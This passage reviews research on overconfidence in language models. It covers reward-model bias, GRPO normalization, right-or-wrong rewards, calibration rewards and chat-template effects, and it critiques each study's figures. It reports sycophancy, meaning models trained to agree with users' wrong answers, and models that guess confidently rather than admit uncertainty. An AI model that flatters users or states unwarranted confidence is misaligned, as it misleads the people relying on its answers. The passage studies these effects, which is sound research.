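Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, followed the bias from the reward model into the trained language model. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have one preferred and one rejected response, and attached random confidence scores to the responses. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. A prompt explained the scale to the reward model, which then had to choose between two responses in each of four tests:

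| Test | The two responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | preferred and rejected, with no scores | the preferred response usually won |
| Scores reversed | preferred with a low score, rejected with a high score | many more rejected responses won |
| Preferred response twice | the same text with a high or low score | the high score usually won |
| Rejected response twice | the same text with a high or low score | the high score usually won |

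The last test is the most informative because a high score on a poor response should lower the reward. The same pattern appeared in a reward model built for PPO and in a DPO model, Tülu 2 7B, whose token probabilities imply a reward for any response.

Leng and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models with their preference-trained versions on CommonsenseQA, asking each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT version of Llama 3 8B used a fairly wide range of scores, whereas the PPO version gave mostly high ones. Tülu 2 7B changed in the same direction after DPO. These comparisons show the overall effect of preference training, so they can't separate the reward model's bias from other effects.

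Their main experiment comes much closer to doing so. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts and added a request for stated confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. One run used the ordinary reward model, and another used the same prompts with a reward model further trained to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. This further training used the existing preference labels and required no answer key.

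The results below are for prompts that asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the ECE of stated confidence, then accuracy. Plain PPO used the ordinary reward model and prompts that didn't ask for confidence.

| Question set | SFT | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Same requests, calibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093, 87.3% | 0.068, 91.1% | 0.096, 90.4% | 0.027, 89.8% |
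| CommonsenseQA | 0.208, 71.8% | 0.173, 76.4% | 0.222, 77.5% | 0.121, 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461, 41.1% | 0.425, 46.5% | 0.548, 44.1% | 0.399, 47.0% |
| Professional subjects from MMLU | 0.431, 48.0% | 0.408, 50.5% | 0.495, 50.1% | 0.385, 50.2% |
| Object counting | 0.505, 48.3% | 0.508, 49.1% | 0.497, 50.3% | 0.479, 50.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.861, 12.2% | 0.884, 11.0% | 0.895, 10.5% | 0.839, 11.9% |

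The comparison between the last two columns matters most. Replacing the reward model lowered ECE on all six question sets and changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell by almost half while accuracy stayed at about 77%. ECE also fell on all six sets when Leng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. These results are strong evidence that the reward for stated confidence controls how much confidence a model states.

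Adding accuracy to ECE gives a rough estimate of mean stated confidence, as in Shen's tests of small models. With the ordinary reward model and requests for confidence, the estimate was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every set. The model had apparently learned to state maximum confidence almost regardless of the question, and its AUROC was never above 0.53. The calibrated reward model lowered the estimate to between 0.87 and 0.98, still far too high on the difficult sets. AUROC rose on five of the six sets, but only to 0.61 at best, and with Mistral it fell on some sets. The calibrated reward model thus did more to correct the overall level of confidence than to make confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

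Another version of the experiment kept the ordinary reward model but deleted the stated confidence before scoring the response. It then increased the reward for high confidence if the response scored above the recent average, and reduced it if the response scored below. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a response scoring 1 point above average received an extra 0.8, while one scoring 1 point below lost 0.8. This lowered the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.046. The improvement therefore depends on changing the reward for stating high confidence, not on retraining the reward model.

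Plain PPO did much less harm than the usual account suggests. In Leng and colleagues' table, its ECE is lower than the SFT model's on four of the six datasets, although they write that it worsened calibration. Estimated mean confidence rose by less than 0.02 on all six, and accuracy usually rose by more. With Mistral, ECE increased on five datasets, by at most 0.017. The large effect appeared only when training included prompts asking the model to state its confidence, which gave the reward model numbers to score. This experiment shows that a biased reward can cause severe overconfidence, but such prompts are rare in ordinary preference data, so it doesn't show that a biased reward is the main cause in released models.

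### Experiments that found little harm

The earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did not significantly increase ECE. They took a LLaMA 7B model that they had already instruction-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, and trained it with PPO for three epochs. They measured calibration from token probabilities on the same three tasks used for the Pythia models, and it did not get worse even with longer training.

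Several features of the experiment made harm to calibration less likely or harder to detect. Instruction tuning had already made the model's calibration worse, so RLHF had less left to damage. Zhu and colleagues trained only small adapters, which had limited the damage in their tests of instruction tuning. They used GPT-4 instead of human raters to rank the responses, and limited responses to 128 tokens. They did not measure hedges or stated confidence, where a preference for confident wording should have its largest effect.

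More recent work has tried to isolate sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list it as one way RLHF can harm calibration, because a model may adjust its confidence to match the user's belief. Fein and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models, which favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer.

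Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in trivia questions. A response earned 1 point for agreeing and lost 1 for contradicting the user, with up to 0.5 extra for words such as "definitely". A comparison model learned correct answers to the same kind of question through SFT. Sahoo then measured answer-token confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions that contained no suggestions from a user:

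| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy reward | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

Calibration did not detectably collapse, despite the paper's title. The sycophantic model's ECE did not differ significantly from that of the original model (p = 0.38) or the SFT model (p = 0.41). The intervals are too wide to exclude a modest effect, and the experiment used only one random seed.

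The experiment is also a weak test of the mechanism. Sahoo describes the starting point as a base model, but Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, and it corrected the planted answer in two of three trial prompts. Training lasted 750 steps, and the main sign that it changed the model was a small rise in the training loss. Because the training also rewarded confident words, a significant result could not have been attributed to sycophancy alone.

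### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different kinds of confidence. Leng and colleagues found large effects on stated confidence when the reward model scored the stated numbers directly. Sahoo, like Zhu and colleagues, found no significant effects on token probabilities. Both results can hold for the same model, because it can learn to write "Confidence: 10" after every answer without changing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D.

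The amount of training also matters, because the sharpening formula describes the end point of training, which a short run may not come near. In Sahoo's experiment, the reward gap between agreeing and contradicting was 2 and β was 0.1. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the optimum would multiply the odds of agreeing by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, and the trained model was presumably far from that. But the runs in which capping DPO's margin made a clear difference went over the data several times.

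Differences between reward models could explain some of the remaining variation. According to the formula, a reward model that often identifies the right answer can sharpen probabilities without causing overconfidence, while an inaccurate one with equally large reward differences cannot. None of these studies reports how accurate its reward model was on the questions used to test calibration, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

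The rise in GPT-4's answer-token ECE after post-training is harder to explain. Raters compare whole responses, and nobody has shown how their preferences would affect the probabilities of single letters on an exam. Work on preference collapse assumes this effect but does not measure it. It is also unclear why Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed decently calibrated after post-training that included preference training, while the Tülu version built on the same base model did not. The two versions differ in data, reward signals and training length, and no published comparison varies these one at a time.

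## Rewards for correct answers as a cause

A reward model fitted to human preferences can favour confident wording whether or not the answer is right. RLVR removes that bias because a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. But an error-free reward can still produce overconfidence, because a model gets the most reward by always giving its most likely answer and never gets more by saying it doesn't know. GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, can also distort probabilities even when the reward favours calibration.

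### Why the likeliest answer takes over

Suppose a model's evidence supports one answer with a probability of 60% and another with 40%. If the model samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so its average reward is 0.52. If it always gives the favourite, its average reward is 0.60. For a model that gives the favourite with probability s, the average reward is

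0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This increases linearly up to s = 1, so training pushes the favourite's probability towards 1. Training with cross-entropy, a proper loss, would stop at 0.6.

Before training, the sampled-answer confidence is 0.6 and the favourite is right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated. At the end of training, the confidence is 1 but the favourite is still right only 60% of the time. The calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.4, even though the grading contained no errors.

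The checking program has the right answer to every training question, so with enough repetition a model could learn each answer and be justifiably certain of it. The argument that rewards for correct answers cause overconfidence applies to groups of questions that the model can't tell apart. If the answer it favours is right on 60 of 100 such questions, that answer earns more reward than the alternative, and the model learns to prefer it on all 100. The model is then just as overconfident on new questions of the same kind.

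A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this sharpening. In the formula for the RLHF optimum, a reward difference of 0.2 with a penalty weight β of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.92 instead of 1. Sharpening can also improve calibration at first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are underconfident when they reason step by step, so sharpening harms calibration in that setting only once confidence exceeds accuracy.

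Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They state that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response unless the objective also rewards randomness. This is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns the full reward. If the question has one right answer, sampled-answer confidence reaches 1 either way, but the probability of any particular wording may be lower.

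Rewarding correct answers affects stated confidence differently, because the reward doesn't depend on the number the model writes. Suppose training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones, and the number in each response stays the same. Accuracy rises by one point, and mean stated confidence rises by at most one point, reaching that maximum only if the right responses state 100% and the wrong ones 0%. This shift therefore cannot widen an existing overconfidence gap.

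Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, raising accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error. Their proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence should match, even though training is raising it. If calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, accounting for that rise in the proof removes the conflict.

### Confidence before and after GRPO

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on five sets, MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions:

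| Kind of confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated | before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell on both measures, although the researchers describe the effect of such training as "calibration degeneration". Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean stated confidence of about 0.90 before training and 0.95 after, so it rose by about 0.05 while accuracy rose by 0.11, which fits the arithmetic above. Training more clearly damaged discrimination, since the AUROC of stated confidence fell almost to chance.

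For token probabilities, their evidence of harm is a rise in positive calibration error (PCE) from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, it includes only some of the terms in ECE and so cannot exceed it, but 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They also report that mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98 during training, but an accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370 on the same test would allow a mean of at most 0.795. Some of these figures presumably come from different calculations, so they are weak evidence of how much harm GRPO did.

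On factual questions, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-14B, a released reasoning model. It answered 72.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.178. On the harder SimpleQA-Verified, it answered 6.6% correctly, with an ECE of 0.661, which implies a mean stated confidence of about 0.7. The researchers connect this overconfidence with right-or-wrong rewards, under which a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. But they measured only the finished model, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of its training.

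### Grading that never favours "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between answering and abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. They prove that abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score under this grading, whatever its beliefs about the right answer.

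Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never invents an answer. Model B is similar except that it always guesses when unsure, so it outscores A on any test that grades answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its rubric, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response that contains errors.

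This scoring rule affects models even if developers never train on the benchmarks, because developers use the scores to choose between versions. RLVR applies the same rule directly as a reward. The argument explains why models guess, but not why they would assign those guesses high probabilities. A model could guess a birthday and add that the guess is almost certainly wrong, and a grader that checks only the date would give it the same score as a confident guess.

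Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when t is 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. It should abstain when t is 0.75, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

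### The penalty as a training reward

An early attempt to train with this penalty failed. Wu and colleagues used GRPO and varied the threshold from prompt to prompt, but their model gave false answers at about the same rate whatever the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

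advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, the right ones get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. A larger penalty increases each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantage, which is their ratio, stays the same. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

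They removed the division but still subtracted the mean. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they scaled down all rewards at high thresholds and increased this scaling gradually. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ordinary RLVR, a fixed penalty or Wu and colleagues' method hardly responded to the threshold.

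When He and colleagues restored the division, abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again, which is good evidence that the division was blocking the signal. Removing the division was not enough, however, because the rates were also nearly identical when the scaling was at full strength from the start.

These results support the claim that the reward influences whether a model guesses or abstains. The reward controls this imperfectly, since 81% is well below the 90% required at the highest threshold. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was below the threshold by an average of 0.381 with the new reward and 0.389 with ordinary RLVR. The model answered fewer of these questions with the new reward, but its answers were hardly more reliable.

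### How GRPO distorts probabilities

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when a model learns to predict probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state a probability p̂ that a chance event will happen. The reward was log p̂ if the event happened and log(1 − p̂) if it did not. Because this is negative cross-entropy, it doesn't favour overconfidence, unlike the reward in the 60/40 example, so any overconfidence must come from another part of training.

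Let p be the true probability of the event, μ₁ the mean reward across the model's predictions when the event happens, and μ₀ the mean when it does not. The true advantage of predicting p̂ is

p(log p̂ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(log(1 − p̂) − μ₀)

All the responses in a GRPO group face the same outcome. GRPO therefore divides the first bracket by σ₁, the standard deviation of rewards when the event happens, and the second by σ₀, the standard deviation when it does not. For large groups, the average advantage is approximately

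(p/σ₁)(log p̂ − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀)(log(1 − p̂) − μ₀)

The division thus reweights the two outcomes, so training proceeds as if the odds of the event were p/(1 − p) multiplied by σ₀/σ₁.

Suppose p is 0.7 and the model's predictions cluster closely around 0.7. A small change in p̂ changes log p̂ by about 1/0.7 times as much and log(1 − p̂) by about 1/0.3 times as much, so σ₀ is 2.33 times σ₁. The true odds are 2.33 to 1, but GRPO trains the model towards odds 2.33 times as high, which is 5.44 to 1, or a probability of 0.84.

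The bias then compounds. Once the predictions cluster around 0.84, σ₀ is 5.44 times σ₁, and the target rises to odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. Each further round multiplies the odds by 2.33, so the predictions move towards 1. If p is below one half, they move towards 0. Using the Brier score as the reward gives the same ratio of σ₀ to σ₁, so it would not prevent this drift.

In simulations with a true probability of 0.7, Bereket and Leskovec found almost no bias when predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. GRPO began to overrate overconfident predictions as predictions concentrated around the true probability, and the bias grew once they had moved beyond it.

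They then compared four training methods in two tests. The first used a minimal model and 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own random rate of "yes" answers, and the model assigned each category one of 99 probabilities. The second used Qwen3-4B and data from experiments with CRISPR, a technique for altering genes or their activity. The model gave a probability from 1% to 99% that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. ECE here compares the predicted probability with how often the event happened.

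| Method | Synthetic data, ECE | CRISPR data, ECE | CRISPR data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO subtracts an estimate from a second network. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. The first two rows differ only in this division, so comparing them clearly identifies it as the cause. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods when Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 50% as "yes".

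The synthetic model trained with GRPO learned to predict the lowest available probability for every category with a rate below one half and the highest for every category with a rate above one half, as the calculation suggests. The CRISPR result may overstate the harm in normal use, because Bereket and Leskovec selected the best checkpoint for the other three methods and tested GRPO at the same step, even though its reward on validation data had begun to fall early in training. A developer who monitored that reward would probably have stopped training sooner.

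This mechanism applies to models that learn to predict the probabilities of chance outcomes. Most reasoning models instead receive a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer. In the 60/40 example, the standard deviation of these rewards is √(s(1 − s)) whichever answer is right, so dividing by it gives neither outcome extra weight. GRPO, RLOO and PPO should all drive s towards 1 in this example. So the ablation is not evidence that GRPO's normalization causes overconfidence in models trained on mathematics.

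### Normalization with more than two outcomes

With more than two possible outcomes, normalization need not cause overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, showed that for large groups, GRPO locally trains a model towards altered probabilities proportional to

qₖ/(σₖ + ε)

where qₖ is the correct probability of outcome k given the model's evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of rewards when k happens, and ε is a small constant. The target stays correct only if every σₖ is the same. It becomes sharper if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but in other cases it can become flatter or shift towards a different outcome. For example, suppose the correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring ε, the target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter and has a different favourite.

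In experiments by Ye and colleagues, normalization sharpened the probabilities. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Before this training, the model scored 0.731.

| Training reward | With normalization | Without normalization |
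|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with normalization made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's, whereas training without it improved them. The researchers gave unusable outputs the worst possible score, which explains part of the difference in the first row, where 121 of 3,188 forecasts were unusable with normalization and 3 without. It cannot explain the difference in the second row, where 10 were unusable with normalization and 13 without. The models' top choices did not differ significantly in accuracy, and most of the deterioration was in calibration.

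### Adding calibration to the reward

If right-or-wrong rewards cause overconfidence, a reward that also scores confidence should remove it. Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2025, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability q of being right, the best confidence to state is q, and the expected reward is then q². Because q² rises with q, the model still does best by choosing its likeliest answer. In the 60/40 example, giving the favourite with a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, whereas giving it with a confidence of 1 earns 0.20.

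The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalty that Kalai et al. propose. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence c is at least a threshold t, gaining 1 − t for a right answer and losing t for a wrong one. He et al. proved that the RLCR reward is twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

RLCR should correct stated confidence but not sampled-answer confidence. The model still gets the most reward by always giving its most likely answer, so repeated samples would all agree even if the model wrote "60%" after each one. The two reruns of RLCR described below did not test this prediction.

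Ma and colleagues reran RLCR on Qwen3-8B. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.139, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, and AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.532. Average accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below the GRPO model's 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The drop was larger on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems.

The method therefore passes the reversal test, but this does not prove that right-or-wrong rewards were the cause. The model's ECE was already 0.435 before the GRPO run, so that run did not create the overconfidence that RLCR removed. Earlier post-training could have created it, with or without such rewards. The Brier term also gives the model direct feedback on how often it is right, which could correct overconfidence from any source.

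DCPO, a variant that Ma and colleagues developed, provides better evidence. The reward for correct answers updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward updates only the stated confidence tokens. The confidence target combines whether the response was correct with the share of correct responses in its group. DCPO had an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, which matches GRPO without a confidence request. Without the separation, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

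This suggests that a right-or-wrong reward can damage stated confidence when it acts on the confidence tokens. But removing the separation also let the confidence reward affect the reasoning, so the comparison changed two things. A cleaner test would give the confidence tokens no reward and apply the right-or-wrong reward only to the other tokens.

He and colleagues reran RLCR on two base models, using mathematics problems and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They scored the models with the threshold rule above, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9:

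| Model and test | RLVR | RLCR | He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all eight benchmarks | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B, all eight benchmarks | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA-Verified | −0.213 | −0.094 | −0.107 |
| Qwen3-30B, SimpleQA-Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

RLCR improved the overall score of both models, but it did not help the larger one on SimpleQA-Verified. That model answered only 8.9% of the questions correctly, so its score of −0.311 means its stated confidence was still far too high. A calibration reward can apparently improve the average score and still fail on obscure facts. RLCR's confidence values were also coarse, since every one that He and colleagues observed was a multiple of 0.1.

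### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A right-or-wrong reward depends only on the final answer, so it may affect confidence differently at different points in the reasoning. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, another by GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

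Li and colleagues measured how strongly the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on one candidate. This measure does not run from 0 to 1, so it can rank problems or solutions but cannot reveal overconfidence. They used it in three ways:

- Before reasoning, they tested whether confidence at the first token could identify the problems that the model would solve by majority vote.
- During reasoning, they stopped attempts whose confidence fell too low, which reduced the number of tokens used.
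- After reasoning, they compared a majority vote among all solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy with all tokens, then 30% | After: accuracy with all votes, then the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

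Before reasoning, the GRPO model was more confident on problems it would later fail than on those it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.320. Reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 0.680, which is higher than that of either of the other methods. The first token therefore contained information about difficulty, but in the wrong direction, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at assessing difficulty. The original model had an AUROC of 0.594, so the additional training caused the reversal.

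After reasoning, only the GRPO model gained from confidence-based voting. Its confidence in correct and incorrect solutions was similar at first and diverged as the reasoning progressed. With on-policy distillation, the model became more confident in incorrect solutions than in correct ones towards the end, which explains why selecting the solutions with the highest confidence lowered accuracy.

The gain from voting may be consistent with the lower AUROC that Ma and colleagues found after GRPO, because the two tests make different comparisons. Ma and colleagues pooled answers to many problems to compute AUROC, while voting compares several attempts at the same problem. GRPO could make it easier to pick the best attempt at one problem while making it harder to tell which problems the model can solve. Li and colleagues' results come from a single starting model, and two of their four test sets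 contain only 30 problems each.

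## The answer format and the way confidence is asked for

The first five explanations attribute overconfidence to training, while the sixth attributes it to the prompt. If the sixth is right, much of the miscalibration that researchers report comes from how they measured it. A list of lettered options implies that one of them is right. Chat markup labels an answer as the model's own. Chat models often begin a reply with "Sure" or "Certainly", so the probability of "B" as the first token can be low even when the model is about to choose B. Asking for a percentage encourages high, round numbers.

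If this view is right, changing the prompt while leaving the model's weights alone should remove a large part of the error.

### Chat markup compared with post-training

The three-condition comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is the most direct test of how chat markup affects calibration. They use "instruction tuning" to mean all of post-training. In every condition, the answer letter followed "Answer:", so an opening "Sure" could not affect the measured confidence. The table gives the ECE of answer-token confidence on MMLU for all six models.

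| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. ECE rose even though average accuracy improved by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. On this measure, the template makes calibration worse in every model, but it is a minor cause.

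The effects differ widely between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training and the chat template did almost equal harm, and in the 70B model the template did slightly more. The small Qwen and Gemma models account for most of the average effect of post-training. The comparison did not include a fourth condition, the base model with the chat template, so it cannot show whether the template does harm only after post-training.

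The paper describes these errors as covering all four options, but the Gemma 3 4B figure fits a calculation that uses only the top answer. That model got 41.9% of the questions wrong. If it put nearly all its probability on one letter each time, its ECE would be about 0.42 for top answers and about 0.21 over all four options. So the figures in this table are probably not comparable with those for P(True) and stated confidence below, which do cover all four.

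### Asking the model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with three direct requests for confidence. For each question they inserted every option in turn as the answer and asked the model to judge it. These are the average ECEs over the six models:

| Condition | P(True) | Stated, percentage | Stated, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
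| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

The researchers conclude that post-training is the root cause of miscalibration here too. That is a fair reading for P(True), whose error nearly triples between the first two rows. The template's effect on P(True) is much less clear, because it lowered ECE in three of the six models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B) and raised it in the other three. The small rise in the average comes mostly from the two Gemma models. The claim that the template aggravates miscalibration therefore holds for answer-token confidence but not in general.

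Post-training cannot be the only cause of overconfidence in stated percentages. The base models already had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, and their average was about two thirds of the average after post-training. Some error in the base models is unsurprising, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the percentage a person would have written.

Two details of the method affect how to interpret these numbers. Only a quarter of the judged answers are right, so a model that stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75. An ECE of 0.6 on this test therefore does not mean that the model is overconfident by 60 points in the answers it would choose itself. The researchers also scored every permitted reply, from 0% to 100% or from "very low" to "very high", instead of letting the models write freely. They corrected each score for the reply's probability without the question and took the highest-scoring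 reply as the model's stated confidence, so even a base model that would have ignored the request was assigned one.

### The ownership test

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. To test this, they varied where the same answer appeared. In one version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how likely it is to be correct. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

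| Models and questions | P(True) | Stated, percentage | Stated, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The gap has the same direction in every case, including in a commercial model. Sycophancy would produce the opposite gap, because it would make a model more confident in the user's answers. The size of the gap varies widely. On MMLU, the gap for phrases was 0.461 in Qwen3 30B and 0.025 in Llama 3.1 70B.

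The researchers call this "ownership bias" and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of phrases from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base models' 0.340. But three out of four judged answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence for every answer would reduce ECE. For stated percentages, mean confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179, almost exactly what a uniform shift would produce. The same shift could make a model underconfident about answers it had chosen itself and usually got right. The tests without options are more reassuring because the models judged a single answer to each question, and ECE still fell by 0.063 to 0.181 on average.

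"Ownership" is also a strong word for what the MMLU test varied. The researchers inserted each of the four answers into the assistant's turn, so the model had not chosen most of them. The tests of stated confidence also changed the wording, asking about "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other. The result could come from the position of the answer, the pronoun or both.

An independent experiment in which the model made real choices supports the ownership reading. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer. In some trials they also included advice from a fictitious second model. They measured answer-token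 confidence, after adjusting it to be calibrated on such questions. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The model now changed the answer about equally often when it was visible (33.2%) and when it was hidden (31.3%). The visible answer was the same kind of text in both experiments, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference between them. This part of the study measured changes of mind rather than confidence, so it supports the claim about overconfidence only indirectly. *Who Flips?* (2026) also measured changes of mind rather than confidence. It gave seven models arguments against their answers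 and, in one condition, told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. Every model abandoned its answer more often in that condition, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

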